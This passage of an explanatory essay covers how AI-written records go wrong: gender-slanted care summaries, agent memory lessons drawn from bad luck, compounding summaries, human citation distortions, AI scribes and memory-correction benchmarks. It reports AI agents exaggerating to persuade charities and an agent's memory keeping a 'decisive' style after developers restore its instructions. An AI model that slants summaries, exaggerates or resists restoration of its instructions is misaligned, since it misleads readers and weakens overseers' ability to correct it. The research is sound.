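possible summaries, and every one of them passes the check. One of the 1,023 contains only the five facts against renewal. It gets the same perfect score as a balanced summary, so the score tells the reader nothing about slant.

A program that searches for omissions, like the one tested on medical notes, would detect the five missing facts. But every summary leaves things out, so someone still has to judge whether the choice of what to omit was one-sided. The program also doesn't check order or wording.

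Readers' impressions aren't a reliable guide to whether a summary is biased. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians thought bias was rare in AI-written summaries of simulated patient records. That is mildly reassuring, but a clinician who reads one summary can't see what the model would have written about a different patient with the same needs.

Researchers can see this by changing one detail of the input that shouldn't matter and comparing the results. For gender, a fair model would satisfy

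$$P(T(x, \text{man}) = t) = P(T(x, \text{woman}) = t)$$

for every possible summary $t$. Here $x$ is everything else in the person's record and $T$ is the summary the model writes, ignoring words such as "he" and "Mrs". Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, adapts this test from a definition known as counterfactual fairness. Two summaries can also differ by luck, so the test needs many pairs. It also detects only slant that depends on the changed detail. A model that played down everybody's mental health equally would pass.

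### Rickman's test on care records

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, used real records from a London local authority, in which social workers had briefly described older people's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman left out descriptions that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, because reversing the gender would have changed the situation. Llama 3, a model from Meta, then rewrote each description with the gender reversed. A program checked that both versions had the same number of sentences, with the same number of words in each. This left records of 617 people, whose average age was 82.5.

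Four models summarised both versions of each record. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma came out in 2024, and two older models, BART and T5, dated from 2019. Each model worked with six different length limits, which gave

$$617 \times 2 \times 4 \times 6 = 29{,}616$$

summaries, or 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

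In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the same 84-year-old, who lived alone, once as a man and once as a woman. The man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite "her limitations". A manager deciding whom to help first would probably choose the man.

The table gives the number of times Gemma and Llama 3 used words from four lists. The original texts used each word equally often for men and women.

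| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |
| Subjective judgements | 22,143 | 22,153 | 14,958 | 14,767 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. The differences in single words were larger: it used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. It used "despite" 753 times for women and 478 times for men, often in sentences about how well a woman was coping. It also tended to open women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes", which may have left less room for their needs. In one pair of summaries, Gemma described the man as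 having delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, and the woman as having "health complications".

By one common measure, Gemma's language was more positive about women. That could harm them in this setting, because councils allocate care based on need.

Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but BART and T5 showed some. BART ended one woman's summary by saying that she made "unwise decisions about her care needs", and left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, too few uses for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that a single sentence like this could still affect how a professional treats the person.

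Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses. Out of about 1.6 million chances to add one of 54 medical terms absent from the source, the models did so 18 times. So the gender differences came mainly from omission, unlike the false mention of suicidal thoughts that the Ada Lovelace Institute heard about. But the check covered only medical terms, so it doesn't show that every statement was true, including the claim that the 84-year-old woman was independent.

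The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because Rickman counted a word only if the difference passed two statistical tests. In a March 2025 working paper, Rickman also reports similar results from about 400 artificial care notes.

The study measured wording, not care decisions. Rickman expects summaries to be most useful to people who don't know the case, such as managers who assign cases to staff. A social worker who later visits the 84-year-old would see how well she moves, but Rickman doubts that visits would fully undo a misleading first impression.

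The results also can't be assumed to hold for newer models. Gemma and Llama 3 belong to the same generation but behaved differently, so a model's age is a poor guide to how it will behave. The task matters too, because a study that Rickman cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 than in other models when they summarised Wikipedia content. Councils would need to test the model they use on the kind of record they keep, and LSE says it is unclear which models they use.

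### How bad luck becomes advice

A record can also be slanted because it gives too much weight to one event. If an agent chose well but was unlucky, the lesson it stores about the failure may lead a later agent to choose badly. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested this with 11 models.

Each of 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales data, offered a choice of two tools, and a log recorded how often each had worked. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145. Nakayashiki scripted four versions of an earlier run, pairing an agent's choice of the better or worse tool with either a success or a temporary fault, so the outcome was no evidence of whether the agent had chosen well. In the example above, one more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other tool's 60.4%.

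A model then wrote a lesson from the run, using instructions from the memory system ReasoningBank. A new session of the same model received the log, the result of the earlier run and one stored note, and chose a tool for the next run. When the better tool had failed by chance and the note was the lesson from that failure, the model chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. With an irrelevant note, or a lesson written from a success, it did so 0.4% of the time. All these sessions received the same log and were told about the failure, so the lesson gave them no new evidence.

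Luck in the other direction, when the worse tool succeeded by chance, had almost no effect. The model chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note.

Some of the harmful lessons contained sensible advice. In one, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to the start of a new run and picked a tool that had succeeded in 196 of 365 runs over one that had succeeded in 309. ReasoningBank's instructions may encourage such lessons, because they require the model to work out why a run failed, which implies that there is something to fix. When Nakayashiki added a reminder to judge the decision by what the agent had known beforehand, the 11.6% fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% with a neutral instruction that also let the model write that nothing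 needed to change.

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the lesson from the failure, but Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. In one lesson, Opus 5.5 wrote that a single failure was "expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool.

Some of the switches may have been reasonable. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the log had no information on whether failures were independent of one another, and about four points when it included a statement that they were. Without that statement, there was reason to suspect that the tool was still broken. Nakayashiki also didn't test a note that only repeated the fact of the failure, so the effect may have come more from the repetition than from the advice.

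### Summaries of summaries

Rickman and Nakayashiki each tested a single step, but organisations often summarise their summaries. A meeting note goes into a monthly report, for example, and the report into a yearly review. Suppose a file on the payment provider starts with ten complaints and ten points in the provider's favour. Each complaint has a 90% chance of surviving each summary, and each favourable point has an 80% chance. After three summaries, the chances are

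$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8^3 \approx 0.51.$$

On average, about seven complaints and five favourable points remain. The file began balanced, but 59% of its points are now complaints, all of them true. Someone who compared each summary only with the previous one would see a small imbalance each time and might reasonably let it pass.

The effect is stronger if the file starts with only one point on each side. The chance that only the complaint survives is 18% after one summary and 36% after three. The chance that only the favourable point survives three summaries is 14%.

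These figures are based on the assumption that every summary is equally likely to drop a given fact. In practice, a fact that survives one summary may be more likely to survive the next, for instance because it is in the title. The imbalance would then grow more slowly.

### Do slanted summaries change what people decide?

Experiments with human readers suggest that slant can affect people's judgement, though most of the evidence concerns shopping and health topics.

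Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often six models changed the tone of product reviews and news interviews when summarizing them. Another model labelled each source and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 26.4% of cases. The two newest models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, changed the tone of 42% and 46% of the interviews, compared with 22–26% for the older ones. As a peer reviewer objected, a single label is a crude measure for a text that mixes praise and criticism. The paper also found that 10.1% of summaries were clearly closer in content to the first third of the source than to the middle third.

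The team then asked 70 people to read either original product reviews or AI-written summaries of them. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading a review. However, the researchers chose examples in which the tone had changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, shows that four older models turned negative reviews into positive summaries in only about 1–2% of cases. More often, they turned a positive review into a neutral summary.

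A larger experiment found smaller effects. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on debated health topics. Each page had an AI summary emphasising benefits, one emphasising harms, or no summary. This is perhaps the closest test of slant in the strict sense, because both kinds of summary can be accurate.

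Each kind of summary shifted people's attitudes in its direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries of harms also affected people's intentions and their support for policies, while summaries of benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy support.

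Order mattered more in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 278 people rated four Amazon products on a five-point scale, first from the description alone, then after reading an AI summary or a set of customer reviews, and again after reading the other. The estimates imply that the summary moved attitudes by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews and 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones. Reviews had about the same influence in either position, and they could overturn an impression created by the summary.

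Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. This is a concern for AI-written records because someone who reads a wiki page often sees only the summary, while the participants always saw the reviews too. Nothing then corrects the reader's first impression, and the reader may not notice how strong it was.

The experiments measured what people said they thought or would do. No manager, doctor or social worker in them acted on a stored record. Some of the summaries also contained false statements, because Wang, Goyal and colleagues reversed the judgements in Amazon's originals to create positive and negative versions covering the same features. The results are good evidence that a summary's tone and position influence people, but weaker evidence about how much an entirely accurate summary could change a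 decision at work.

### When is a selection unfair?

Every summary has to select, so it may seem unreasonable to call selection a fault. The area chair overseeing peer review of the paper by Alessa and colleagues raised a similar objection to the team's claim that all parts of an interview are equally relevant. The chair replied that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising.

A change of tone can even be an improvement. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) examined 41,331 summaries of articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, made by three web browsers. The summaries were broadly accurate and had less political bias and negative emotion than the articles. Someone who wants to know what happened may be better off with such a summary, but it would mislead someone studying how angry the coverage was.

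Whether a summary selects facts fairly depends on the decision it is used for. A reasonable test is whether someone making that decision after reading the whole source would have given real weight to what the model left out or played down. A manager deciding how urgently an 84-year-old needs help has to know about poor mobility and the lack of a care package, but probably not whether the person lives in a town house. By this test, a very narrow summary can be fair. A list of a patient's allergies leaves out almost everything else about the patient, but it may be all a pharmacist needs to check a prescription for allergy risks.

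Swapping a detail, as Rickman did, can provide evidence of unfairness. If changing "Mr" to "Mrs" changes which needs the model mentions, the person's needs can't explain the difference. But someone must first decide that the detail is irrelevant. Rickman notes that gender sometimes matters to a case, and in those cases the summary should reflect it.

The test is harder to apply to records that people keep for years, because the writer may not know which decisions they will affect. In March, the engineers at the software firm needed to find out why refunds had failed, so a page listing only the 14 failures was fair. In August, the manager used the same page to decide whether to renew the contract, although the 2,000 successful refunds and the low fees also mattered to that decision. Similarly, Qwen's lesson about backup tools was good advice for an agent whose tool had just failed, but it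 misled an agent choosing a tool for a new run.

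## How do these failures compare with those of human-written records?

A careless engineer could have written the same one-sided page about refunds, and the manager would have misread it in the same way. People have always dropped hedges, quoted selectively and copied old mistakes into new files. So a sceptic can argue that AI-written records introduce few new kinds of failure, and research on human authors supports much of that argument.

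### How a hypothesis became a fact

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced belief in one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein then injures the fibres. Greenberg searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for every English-language paper that discussed the claim up to October 2007, and found 242 papers with 675 citations among them.

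Four papers, all from one laboratory, reported data supporting the claim, and six reported data that weakened or contradicted it. The four received 94% of the citations to these data, about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Nobody had refuted the six, and two of them came from the same laboratory as the four.

Reviews with no new data did much to spread the claim. Greenberg counted the chains of citations between papers, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by a single research group.

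Part of the claim also lost its hedge. An early paper suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but a later one cited it as stating that the deposits come before other damage to the fibres. Of the 37 citations used to support this point about timing, nine led to papers that didn't mention timing. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant proposals and found selective or distorted citation in eight of them. At least one proposal used the supposed fact about timing to justify its research. Kwon calls this factwashing, and in this case it happened without language models.

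Greenberg studied belief in the claim and did no experiments to test whether it was true. Deciding what a citation implies takes judgement, and a colleague checked only 17% of the papers. Greenberg also picked a claim that was already widely accepted, so the study can't show how often this happens in medicine.

### A five-sentence letter

The second case probably did more harm. In 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. According to Becker's editorial in the *BMJ*, the letter reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital patients, about a third of whom had received narcotics. It gave no evidence about people who take such drugs at home for years.

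In 2017 Leung and colleagues looked up all 608 citations of the letter, and two reviewers independently judged how each citing article described it. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, 72% of the articles used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and 81% didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. CBS News quotes an article that described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction". Citations rose sharply when the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in the mid-1990s.

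Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America by reassuring doctors. But a count of citations can't show how many prescriptions the letter influenced, and drug companies had other ways to persuade doctors. The mistake is also easy to repeat, as Inverse did when its report on the analysis summed up the letter as a finding about patients with chronic pain.

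### Copying in hospital notes

Doctors also copy on a large scale. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, examined all 104 million notes that staff at one American health system wrote between 2015 and 2020. A program marked text as duplicated if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's record. By that measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were copies. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Nearly half of the copied text came from someone else's notes.

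The program recognised only exact copies, so it missed anything staff had reworded. It may also have counted some standard templates as copying. More importantly, Steinkamp and colleagues measured copying but didn't count mistakes, which they warn can spread through a record until nobody can correct every copy.

They don't blame individual doctors either. The software requires a new note for each visit and each author, so copying is the easiest way to keep important facts visible. They recommend shared documents that staff can edit and that keep earlier versions, with wikis as one model. An AI-maintained wiki could fill that role. There would then be only one page to correct, but every reader would depend on it.

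### A joke that acquired a source

The circular confirmation that can occur between agents also occurs in human-written records. In July 2008 a student named Dylan Breves edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Within about a year the name had spread to hundreds of websites, and it later appeared in British newspapers and a book from the University of Chicago. By 2014 Wikipedia was citing a 2010 *Telegraph* article to support the name, according to a *New Yorker* piece by Eric Randall, reposted on facts.museum. An online search found no use of the name before Breves's edit.

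The blog post *Wikipedia is an error multiplier* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) describes two Wikipedia editors who tried to verify a term. Every use they found elsewhere led back to Wikipedia, and Wikipedia deleted the article. The post adds that printed encyclopedias recycled errors too, though more slowly. A sceptic can reasonably see AI as one more step towards faster recycling of errors.

### Human and AI notes on the same visits

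These precedents show that people make the same kinds of error as AI, but not whether AI makes more of them. Finding out requires having people and AI write from the same material, which a few medical studies have done.

In a study that Ashok Reddy led for the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports that the gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale.

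The test conditions favored the clinicians over the software. NEJM Clinician notes that two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the doctor and patient wore masks. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge, in a news report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), that the clinicians didn't have to write under the constraints of ordinary work. Clinicians with other patients waiting would probably have written worse notes.

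A smaller trial had a different result when it compared AI notes with the ones clinicians had written for the same real appointments. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, the AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were more thorough (4.56 against 3.94 out of 5) and better organised (4.67 against 3.89), but slightly less accurate (4.67 against 4.83). With only 18 pairs of notes, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

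The two studies suggest that how AI scribes compare with clinicians depends on whether the clinicians can concentrate on the note. The scribes did worse than clinicians who could, and about as well as or slightly better than clinicians writing notes during their normal work. The results may also differ partly because the studies used different products and recordings.

### Where an AI author differs

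Some differences between AI-written and human-written records, most obviously volume, don't show up when notes are scored one at a time. The Permanente Medical Group, a large American medical practice, made an AI scribe available to 10,000 physicians and staff in October 2023. According to a summary reposted by Ethical Psychology (2025), 3,442 physicians had used it within ten weeks. AI may add to the excess of notes, but it didn't create it. The staff in Steinkamp's study already averaged nearly 48,000 notes a day, far more than anyone could check.

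Speed could matter more. The aardvark joke took about two years to get from Wikipedia into the *Telegraph* and somewhat longer to return to Wikipedia as a citation. Agents that share a memory store can write a note, copy it into a ticket and cite the ticket within an hour. That leaves people less time to notice an error, though one that causes trouble within an hour may be easier to trace.

A rushed doctor's note often has fragments and gaps, which are a sign to read it carefully, but an AI scribe can write a smooth paragraph about something it misheard. *For the record*, a review of research on these tools, notes that the drafts read fluently but can contain omissions and inventions serious enough to change a patient's care. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists rated AI notes especially well on comprehensibility and somewhat lower on accuracy and thoroughness.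 Reddy's raters, however, scored the AI notes lower on organisation too, so not all AI notes are polished.

AI authors may also be more likely to make **the same mistakes as each other**. Two people who take notes at a meeting will often miss different things, so a reader can compare their notes. Two copies of one model share the same parameters and tend to have the same weaknesses. If each note has a chance $p$ of missing a certain fact, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two notes' errors, the chance that both miss it is

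$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

Suppose each of two notes has a 10% chance of missing a fact ($p$ = 10%). If their errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), both miss it 1% of the time. That rises to 5.5% with a correlation of 0.5. If the errors are identical, it is 10%, and the second note adds nothing. Slant can also be shared across records. A social worker who plays down women's needs affects one caseload, but a council that used Gemma for every summary could have the same slant in all its files.

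Different products can also share errors. For example, two of three AI scribes recorded a thumb splint that the doctor had only suggested. People's errors are hardly independent either when they copy from each other. Nearly all the citation chains in the 242 papers Greenberg studied ran through the same four reviews, even though most of the papers may have had different authors.

An advantage of shared errors is that a developer can correct them all at once, which nobody can do with the habits of several thousand doctors. When testers found that Scout added up doses wrongly, its developers changed one instruction.

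With a human record, an investigator can often ask the author what a sentence meant. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that Jick, who was still alive in 2017, regretted how others had used his letter. An AI agent can also explain a note from an earlier session, but it has only the note and whatever else is on file, so its explanation is a guess that may sound like a recollection. People also forget and reinterpret what they wrote. If the organisation keeps the agent's full log, an investigator can see exactly what the model read, which is more than most human authors can offer. But organisations often don't keep this material; the AI scribe at the Permanente Medical Group, for example, retained no audio.

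**Responsibility** for a note in the NHS rests with the clinician, whether or not AI drafted it. But the clinician may not have chosen any of the words in an AI-drafted note, and when an agent updates a wiki overnight, there may be nobody who signs its work. Named authors signed every paper that Greenberg examined, yet the claim still spread. Greenberg points out that repeating an accepted claim can help researchers to publish and win grants. An AI scribe has no such career incentive, although the agents in AI Village did exaggerate when they were trying to persuade charities.

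### Where AI could keep better records

Many of the failures in the human cases were tedious to check. Greenberg screened 766 papers to map one claim. *Micropublications*, a 2014 proposal that draws on Greenberg's work, would have researchers publish claims in a form that lets software trace each one to its data. But somebody has to write those links, and few people want to. A model can attach a source to every statement as it writes, as EvoWiki does, and can reopen each source later to see whether it supports the statement. Even a crude check should have flagged many of the nine citations that led to papers with nothing about timing.

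A model can also compare every page of a wiki with every other page, which no team would do by hand. That might catch a drug listed as current on one page and stopped on another. Comparing pages would have been less useful for the amyloid claim, because the influential reviews agreed with one another. Six papers contradicted the claim, but hardly anybody cited them, so the model would have had to search beyond the accepted sources.

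Rewording may cancel some of these gains. Steinkamp and colleagues could find copied text because staff had pasted it word for word. An AI scribe that writes each note afresh may copy less, but when an agent paraphrases an old note, a program can't detect the copying by searching for ten identical words in a row. Unless the paraphrase links to the original, it looks like a new observation.

### Which differences have researchers measured?

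The best-measured difference is in the quality of individual medical notes, and those results conflict. Neither Reddy's study nor the smaller trial followed the notes to see whether later readers repeated their errors. Two studies of human records did follow claims over time, Greenberg's through about 15 years of papers and Leung and colleagues' through 37, but neither included AI authors for comparison. DELEGATE-52 scored only models, so its results don't show how much of a ledger a human clerk would have damaged.

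The concerns about speed, shared errors and absent authors rest mostly on reasoning about how models work and on single cases. They are plausible, and the one about shared errors seems the most serious because it weakens the usual remedy of asking for a second opinion. But none of the cases shows how much extra harm an AI author causes. The expected benefits of constant checking are just as uncertain. For example, Chen and colleagues compared EvoWiki with other software, not with a wiki maintained by a careful person.

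Researchers could compare human and AI records more fairly by having a group of human note-takers and several models cover the same months of meetings, each maintaining a wiki under its normal time pressure. People who had attended none of the meetings would then use the wikis to make decisions with known right answers. The researchers could count the wrong decisions and trace each one to the note that caused it.

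## Why do false entries survive correction?

Deleting a false note after tracing a wrong decision to it is only part of correcting the error. A full correction requires noticing the error, finding the entry, finding everything that people or models derived from it, and changing what readers already believe.

In an invented example, a furniture maker buys foam from a supplier whose fire-safety certificate ran until 31 May. In June an AI agent goes through the firm's folder of certificates, finds only the old one and writes in the wiki, "The foam supplier's certificate has lapsed." The supplier had renewed it in April, but the new certificate was still in somebody's inbox. Three more texts follow from the entry:

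- The purchasing manager reads it and writes a memo recommending a different supplier.
- A second agent reads the memo and opens a ticket to stop all foam orders.
- A model writes the quarterly summary, with the line "One of our 12 suppliers no longer meets our safety requirements."

In July, somebody opens the email with the new certificate and deletes the wiki entry. The memo, the ticket and the summary remain. A search for "certificate" may find the memo but would miss the summary, which doesn't contain the word or the supplier's name. The purchasing manager, who read the entry in June, has no reason to look at it again.

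### Noticing the error

The firm found this error by luck. A memory system could reduce the need for luck by detecting when a new statement contradicts an old one. The products that Kwon tested updated their notes when a correction came up in the same session, but many corrections arrive weeks or months later.

In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six memory systems on conversations written for 12 invented users. Each user had about 52 conversations, spread over four simulated years. Sometimes a user's situation really changed, for instance when the user moved house. Sometimes a later conversation contained a false statement about something that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. In other cases, two statements only seemed to conflict, for instance when a user liked coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

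The table shows the percentage of right answers each system gave in the first two kinds of case. The last column shows how often the system recognised, when asked, that the user's history contained contradictory statements.

| System | Right after a real change | Right after a false contradiction | Recognised the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 25.0 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 20.8 |
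| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 20.3 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 23.6 |
| mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 15.3 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 6.9 |

No system recognised more than about a quarter of the contradictions. Memobase often gave the right answer without recognising the conflict. That is enough for the user who asked, but the false statement may stay in the store for the next reader.

The middle column is a poor measure of correction. Tao and colleagues always counted the earlier statement as true, so a system that took the later statement for a correction was marked wrong. In the foam example, the earlier statement was the false one. The recognition score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which statement is true.

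Most wrong answers occurred when the system failed to retrieve the entry it needed. This helps explain the low scores, since a model can't compare two statements if only one is in its context. Accuracy also fell when more conversations separated the two statements. The conversations were simulated. All the systems ran on a small model, GPT-5.0 mini, so a stronger model might do better.

### Finding the entry and what came from it

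Even after someone notices an error, its text may be stored in more places than they expect. Memory products use old entries when writing new ones, so a detail can pass from a message into a stored fact and then into a summary. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a test in which 2,795 turns of conversation led to 967 such model-written entries. The researchers also read mem0's code and found that version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. That copy could help someone investigate a past decision, but it also preserves text that a user may have wanted erased.

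Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether an agent can still reveal a deleted message when a summary of it survives. They told an agent an invented secret code, had the system summarise its records, and deleted the original message. When they asked for the code, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave it in about two thirds of cases. Agents that had never received the code never produced it. The summary was just the old records joined together, so it always contained the code. The test therefore shows how readily a model repeats information left in a summary, and real summaries would preserve less.

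A second test is closer to the quarterly summary. The full code no longer appeared anywhere, so someone who searched the memory for it would have found nothing to delete. But its three parts were in separate records, along with a rule for joining them, and three small models put the code back together in 62–99% of cases.

Most memory products don't trace what was derived from an entry. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted or corrected source records in six memory systems, or changed the software interface that stored procedures relied on. Afterwards, 92.4–99.7% of the agents' actions in the test still used information that the change had made invalid. None of the six systems had a function for withdrawing everything derived from a source.

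### Doyle's truth maintenance system

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977), and more fully in a 1979 account, Doyle described a program that records the reasons for each belief and updates its beliefs when an assumption no longer holds. The survey *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that each belief is marked IN (accepted) or OUT (not accepted) and has one or more justifications that link it to other beliefs. When a belief loses its support, the program marks it OUT and follows the links to the beliefs that depended on it.

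If the furniture maker had stored its reasons in this way, the links would have looked like this:

| Belief | Recorded reason | Status once the firm files the new certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate has lapsed (wiki entry) | The old one ran until 31 May, and no renewal is on file | OUT |
| The firm should change supplier (memo) | The certificate has lapsed | OUT |
| The firm should stop ordering foam (ticket) | The firm should change supplier | OUT |
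| One of 12 suppliers fails the requirements (summary) | The certificate has lapsed | OUT |

The first belief rests partly on there being no renewal, which Doyle's design allows as a reason. Filing the new certificate therefore starts the process, even if nobody has noticed the false entry. The program also reaches the summary, because it follows the stored links rather than searching for words.

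A belief with a second, independent reason stays IN. If the ticket also gave three late deliveries as sufficient grounds to stop ordering, it would rightly survive. But two beliefs that support only each other both go OUT, because the program requires every chain of reasons to start from something outside the loop. This rule would prevent a note and a ticket from confirming each other. Stored reasons could also reveal when an error is being reproduced.

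Marking a belief OUT gives somebody a list of texts to repair, but it doesn't rewrite the memo or bring back cancelled orders. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents and adds that each revision should return to entries that failed their checks last time, so that unfinished repairs stay on the list.

### Where stored reasons fall short

False entries are hard to correct mainly because AI-written records seldom contain their reasons in a usable form. *Always-On Agents* points out that when a system condenses its records, it may destroy the links that a later deletion would need to follow.

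Tracing and correcting everything derived from a faulty entry works almost by definition when there is a complete record of what came from what, and two tests supplied one. Zhao and colleagues built a system that withdraws everything derived from a faulty source before repairing any of it, and the share of actions using invalid information fell to zero. Saleh and colleagues recovered no more deleted codes once they had removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted message.

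Withdrawing entries can also remove correct details that an agent could have used. After a correction, Zhao and colleagues' system produced valid replacements for 45.1% of the repairable entries in one set of tasks and 33.1% in another. After a deletion, the figures were 22.4% and 5.1%. The remaining entries stayed out of use, and some of them probably contained such details.

Models can try to work out for themselves which conclusions depend on which evidence. *RECON* (Arya, 2026) tested AI systems on long, invented case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. Each file announced that some piece of evidence, such as a contaminated sample, was no longer valid. The systems had to decide which conclusions no longer held and which still had support from other evidence, but they didn't have to notice the error themselves. Four memory products scored between 0.49 and 0.71, where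 1 is perfect, and the best model that read the whole file scored 0.36.

Recorded reasons can also be incomplete because the model records them when it writes the entry. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied entries that an assistant works out from many records, such as a list of the user's "important contacts", defined as those with at least a certain number of recent meetings. One version of their memory system rechecked an entry whenever a record the model had cited for it changed. It missed 16.9% of the entries that needed updating after ordinary changes to the records, and 32.4% after the user redefined terms such as "important". Most misses involved a meeting or message that arrived after the entry was written, which the model couldn't have cited, or one that had become too old to count.

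Xu and colleagues also separated noticing a change from repairing the entry. If $m$ is the share of changed entries that the memory fails to notice, $r$ the share of noticed entries that it repairs correctly, and $a$ the share of unnoticed entries that are right anyway, then the share that ends up right is

$$(1 - m)\,r + m\,a.$$

With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, 7.5% of the affected entries were right when new definitions were never detected ($m = 1$). When nearly every change was detected, 6.7% were right, because the model usually got the new list wrong as well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got 91.8% of such entries right when it could read every relevant record, but only 50.0% when it worked from a selection. The furniture maker's count of unsafe suppliers is the same kind of entry, so flagging it helps only if whoever recounts has all 12 certificates.

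### An agent with its old instructions back

When a developer restores one file, other stored text can keep the agent's behaviour from returning to what it was. The agent is still easier to correct than the purchasing manager in one respect, because it retains no claim about the foam supplier's certificate once it has no text about the supplier.

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) reports a small experiment on this question from April 2026. An agent running on GPT-4.1 mini had a file describing its character, which originally said it was careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this description with one of a brisk, decisive agent, then had the agent talk to a user who kept asking for quick answers with few caveats. The agent could store these conversations in memory. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memory in place.

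Under each condition, the agent advised on five risky decisions, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Self-description | Memory | Decisive style | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | None | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive | From the conversations | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Careful again | From the conversations | 5.4 | 3.6 |

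Tallam divides the shift that remained after the restoration by the original shift:

$$\frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68.$$

A ratio of 0 would mean the agent had returned completely to its earlier style, and a ratio of 1 would mean restoring the file had made no difference. About two thirds of the change survived. Anyone who checked only the self-description would have thought the agent was back to normal.

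Tallam calls the result preliminary, and the ratio deserves little weight. It comes from five tasks, one family of models and an AI judge from that family. A one-point change in one task's score would move the ratio by 0.04.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with an agent that kept its careful description throughout. The stored conversations were full of explicit requests for speed, so that agent might have become brisk after reading them too. The change may therefore have survived because the agent was following the user's stated wishes, and the edited self-description may have contributed nothing. Either way, memory can outweigh a restored instruction file, so a developer who wants the old behaviour back has to check both.

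### Why people go on using a withdrawn claim

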